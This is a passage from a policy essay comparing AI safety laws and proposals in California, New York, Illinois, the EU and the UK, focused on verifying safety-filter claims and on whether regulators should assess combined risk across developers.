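This gives a published mitigation claim some legal weight. If a company wrote that its filter checked all traffic while its managers knew that it did not, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. But the ban exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its filter checked all traffic might therefore be safe, and the dispute would be about whether that belief was reasonable without comparing the traffic counts. If courts accepted unchecked belief as reasonable, companies would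 have little legal reason to check. They could also lower the risk of a lawsuit by writing "we apply appropriate safeguards" instead of "the filter reads every request".

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Experience in 2026 partly supports this objection. An outside tip revealed that contractors had a key to Anthropic's unreleased models, but no tip seems to have exposed the missing biology filters in eleven months.

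In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably. They see it as a way out of a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The law also produces evidence for later, perhaps stricter, rules.

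The two views conflict less than they seem to, because having the power to verify is different from verifying routinely. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well but are not entirely disinterested, because one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state agency that receives the companies' reports.

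### What an auditor has to check

Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that companies would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator would assess large developers and publish yearly reports. These reports could move towards a joint assessment by comparing companies, but a list of companies that each follow their own rules would not be enough.

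Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315. Tam describes its yearly audits, which start in 2028, as independent compliance audits. Such an audit compares what a company does with what it has to do. An auditor can ask for traffic counts if the company's framework specifies that the filter reads every request on every route, but has little to test if the framework promises only strong safeguards. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks should be as one of the main choices California has to make, and the usefulness of audits in Illinois may depend on the same choice.

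California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who assess compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Compliance and safety assessments can reach opposite results. A company may follow a weak framework perfectly and pass on compliance while its model remains dangerous, and another may have a safe model but careless paperwork. The safety assessment matters more for proof of mitigation because it examines whether the filter works, not only whether the company did what it said it would. Independence standards help with both, but an assessor can be separate from the developer and still check very little,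 as the Nimrod's independent adviser did.

### The proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would change SB 53's approach considerably. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. Developers would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also need verified procedures for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

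The plan also includes a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. This would be one of the few limits in AI law on a company's total activity rather than on each model, but it would not cap the total across companies. Wiblin supports the plan and wants it to go further. None of it is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

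On the same day, the House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain has no general law on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation to test models. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of risk thresholds, independent verification of safety claims, and any requirement for safety evidence before release.

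Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that companies told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

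Under that last rule, either change in the earlier filter examples could trigger a new assessment if it was large enough. Connecting a new phone app changes how people use the model, and lowering the filter's sensitivity changes a safeguard. The regulator would still have to learn about the change, and companies make many small ones.

The committee thinks ministers should set the thresholds for what risk society accepts, with technical advice from the institute. This implies a limit on total risk, because people are exposed to every model in use. But the proposed duties apply to individual systems, so the regulator would still need a way to divide that limit among the systems it designates.

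A proposal in an earlier parliamentary report could cover the suppliers of shared components. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone in the AI supply chain to carry out checks, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee's concern was human rights, but such a rule could also apply to a company that sells a safety filter to twelve developers without releasing any chat model itself.

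The British government has so far committed to less. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement under which independent experts can check that developers manage their risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion. It is still open whether these experts would examine the combined risk from all developers as well as each developer's own.

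| Law or proposal | What it looks at | Baseline | Documented mitigation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | One model | Less advanced models | A report for each model | The company, usually an outside evaluator, and the Commission if it chooses |
| California SB 53 | Harm from one incident | Public sources other than AI | A company framework and a report for each model | The attorney general, mainly after a suspected violation |
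| California's November plan | Each developer and its models | Standards set by the state | Yes, including shutdown procedures | Independent verifiers |
| House of Commons committee | Each designated system | Risk that ministers accept | Evidence before release | Independent evaluators and a new regulator |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares US state bills with rules elsewhere and finds that they are converging on how to govern "a model", with many of the same measures, such as a published safety framework and a risk assessment. The table fits that finding. These laws and proposals increasingly address proof of mitigation, but none clearly requires anyone to estimate the combined risk of models from different companies.

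### Should the law require a joint assessment?

A legislature could impose such a duty on every developer before each release, or it could have a public body assess the whole market periodically. The usual objections are much stronger against the first option.

The most basic difficulty is getting the data. No company knows enough about its rivals' models and safeguards to assess them, but a regulator that receives reports from every company could start with those. If twelve reports described the same filter, the regulator could order one thorough test of it without estimating any probabilities.

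Adding up the risks would be much harder, because the companies measure risk differently. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, while Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons can use the best models of 2023 as its baseline. Two "low" ratings can't be added together if they use different baselines and consider different attackers. A regulator could require every developer to use the same baseline date and set of threats, but experts might still disagree about the method. Hacker and colleagues cite work on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each describe systemic risk legitimately yet reach incompatible results.

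Companies would also object that a joint assessment exposes trade secrets. Details of a filter could help a competitor copy it or an attacker get past it. Holding these details for the whole industry in one office would add to the danger, since a thief could learn which flaw affects the most products. But the office could collect only the name and version of each safeguard, the routes it covers and a summary of its test results, and inspect the rest on the company's premises. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, so a law can let the state see information that is withheld from the public.

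Delay is a good argument against assessing the whole market before every release. With fifty releases a year and a four-week joint assessment for each, about four assessments would be under way at any time, and the assessors working on each would have to guess the results of the others. A public body could instead publish a joint assessment twice a year while releases continued. Each assessment would be up to six months out of date before the next one, so developers would also have to report new shared components when they adopt them. Banning a release until the next assessment would make sense only if the release would be hard to reverse, such as that of an open-weight model with dangerous abilities.

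Responsibility is harder to settle, because a company can't repair a rival's filter and it would be unfair to hold a careful developer liable for a careless one. But counting other models' risk doesn't require blaming one developer for it. In the salmon case, the court required the agency to consider harm that others had caused without holding the agency responsible for that harm. Similarly, each AI developer could have a duty to report accurately on its own models, and the public body could have a duty to combine the reports.

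The EU already divides work this way in finance. After the 2008 crisis it created the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole while other authorities supervise individual banks. The board can issue warnings and recommendations but can't give orders to a bank. An AI board with the same limited powers could warn that half the market depended on one supplier and recommend that regulators test it, but it would need good access to data.

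Some criticisms of the concept of systemic risk in EU law would also apply to such a board. Hacker and colleagues report worries that a vague concept hands political choices to officials, that overlapping assessments could hold back innovation, and that the process may create only an appearance of control. The House of Commons committee's idea that ministers should set the acceptable risk would partly address the first worry. The last worry would apply less to a board with access to the companies' records than to one that read only their summaries.

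The hardest problem is deciding what to do when the total risk is too high. Much of it may come from models that a national regulator has no power over. The House of Commons committee observes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. If the regulator could act only against domestic companies, it might restrict the best-protected models in the market and leave the riskiest ones in use. If it did nothing, the joint assessment would only warn of the risk. A middle course would be to require stronger protection from the companies it does regulate, for example by limiting how many products may rely on one filter, even where those companies did not create most of the risk.
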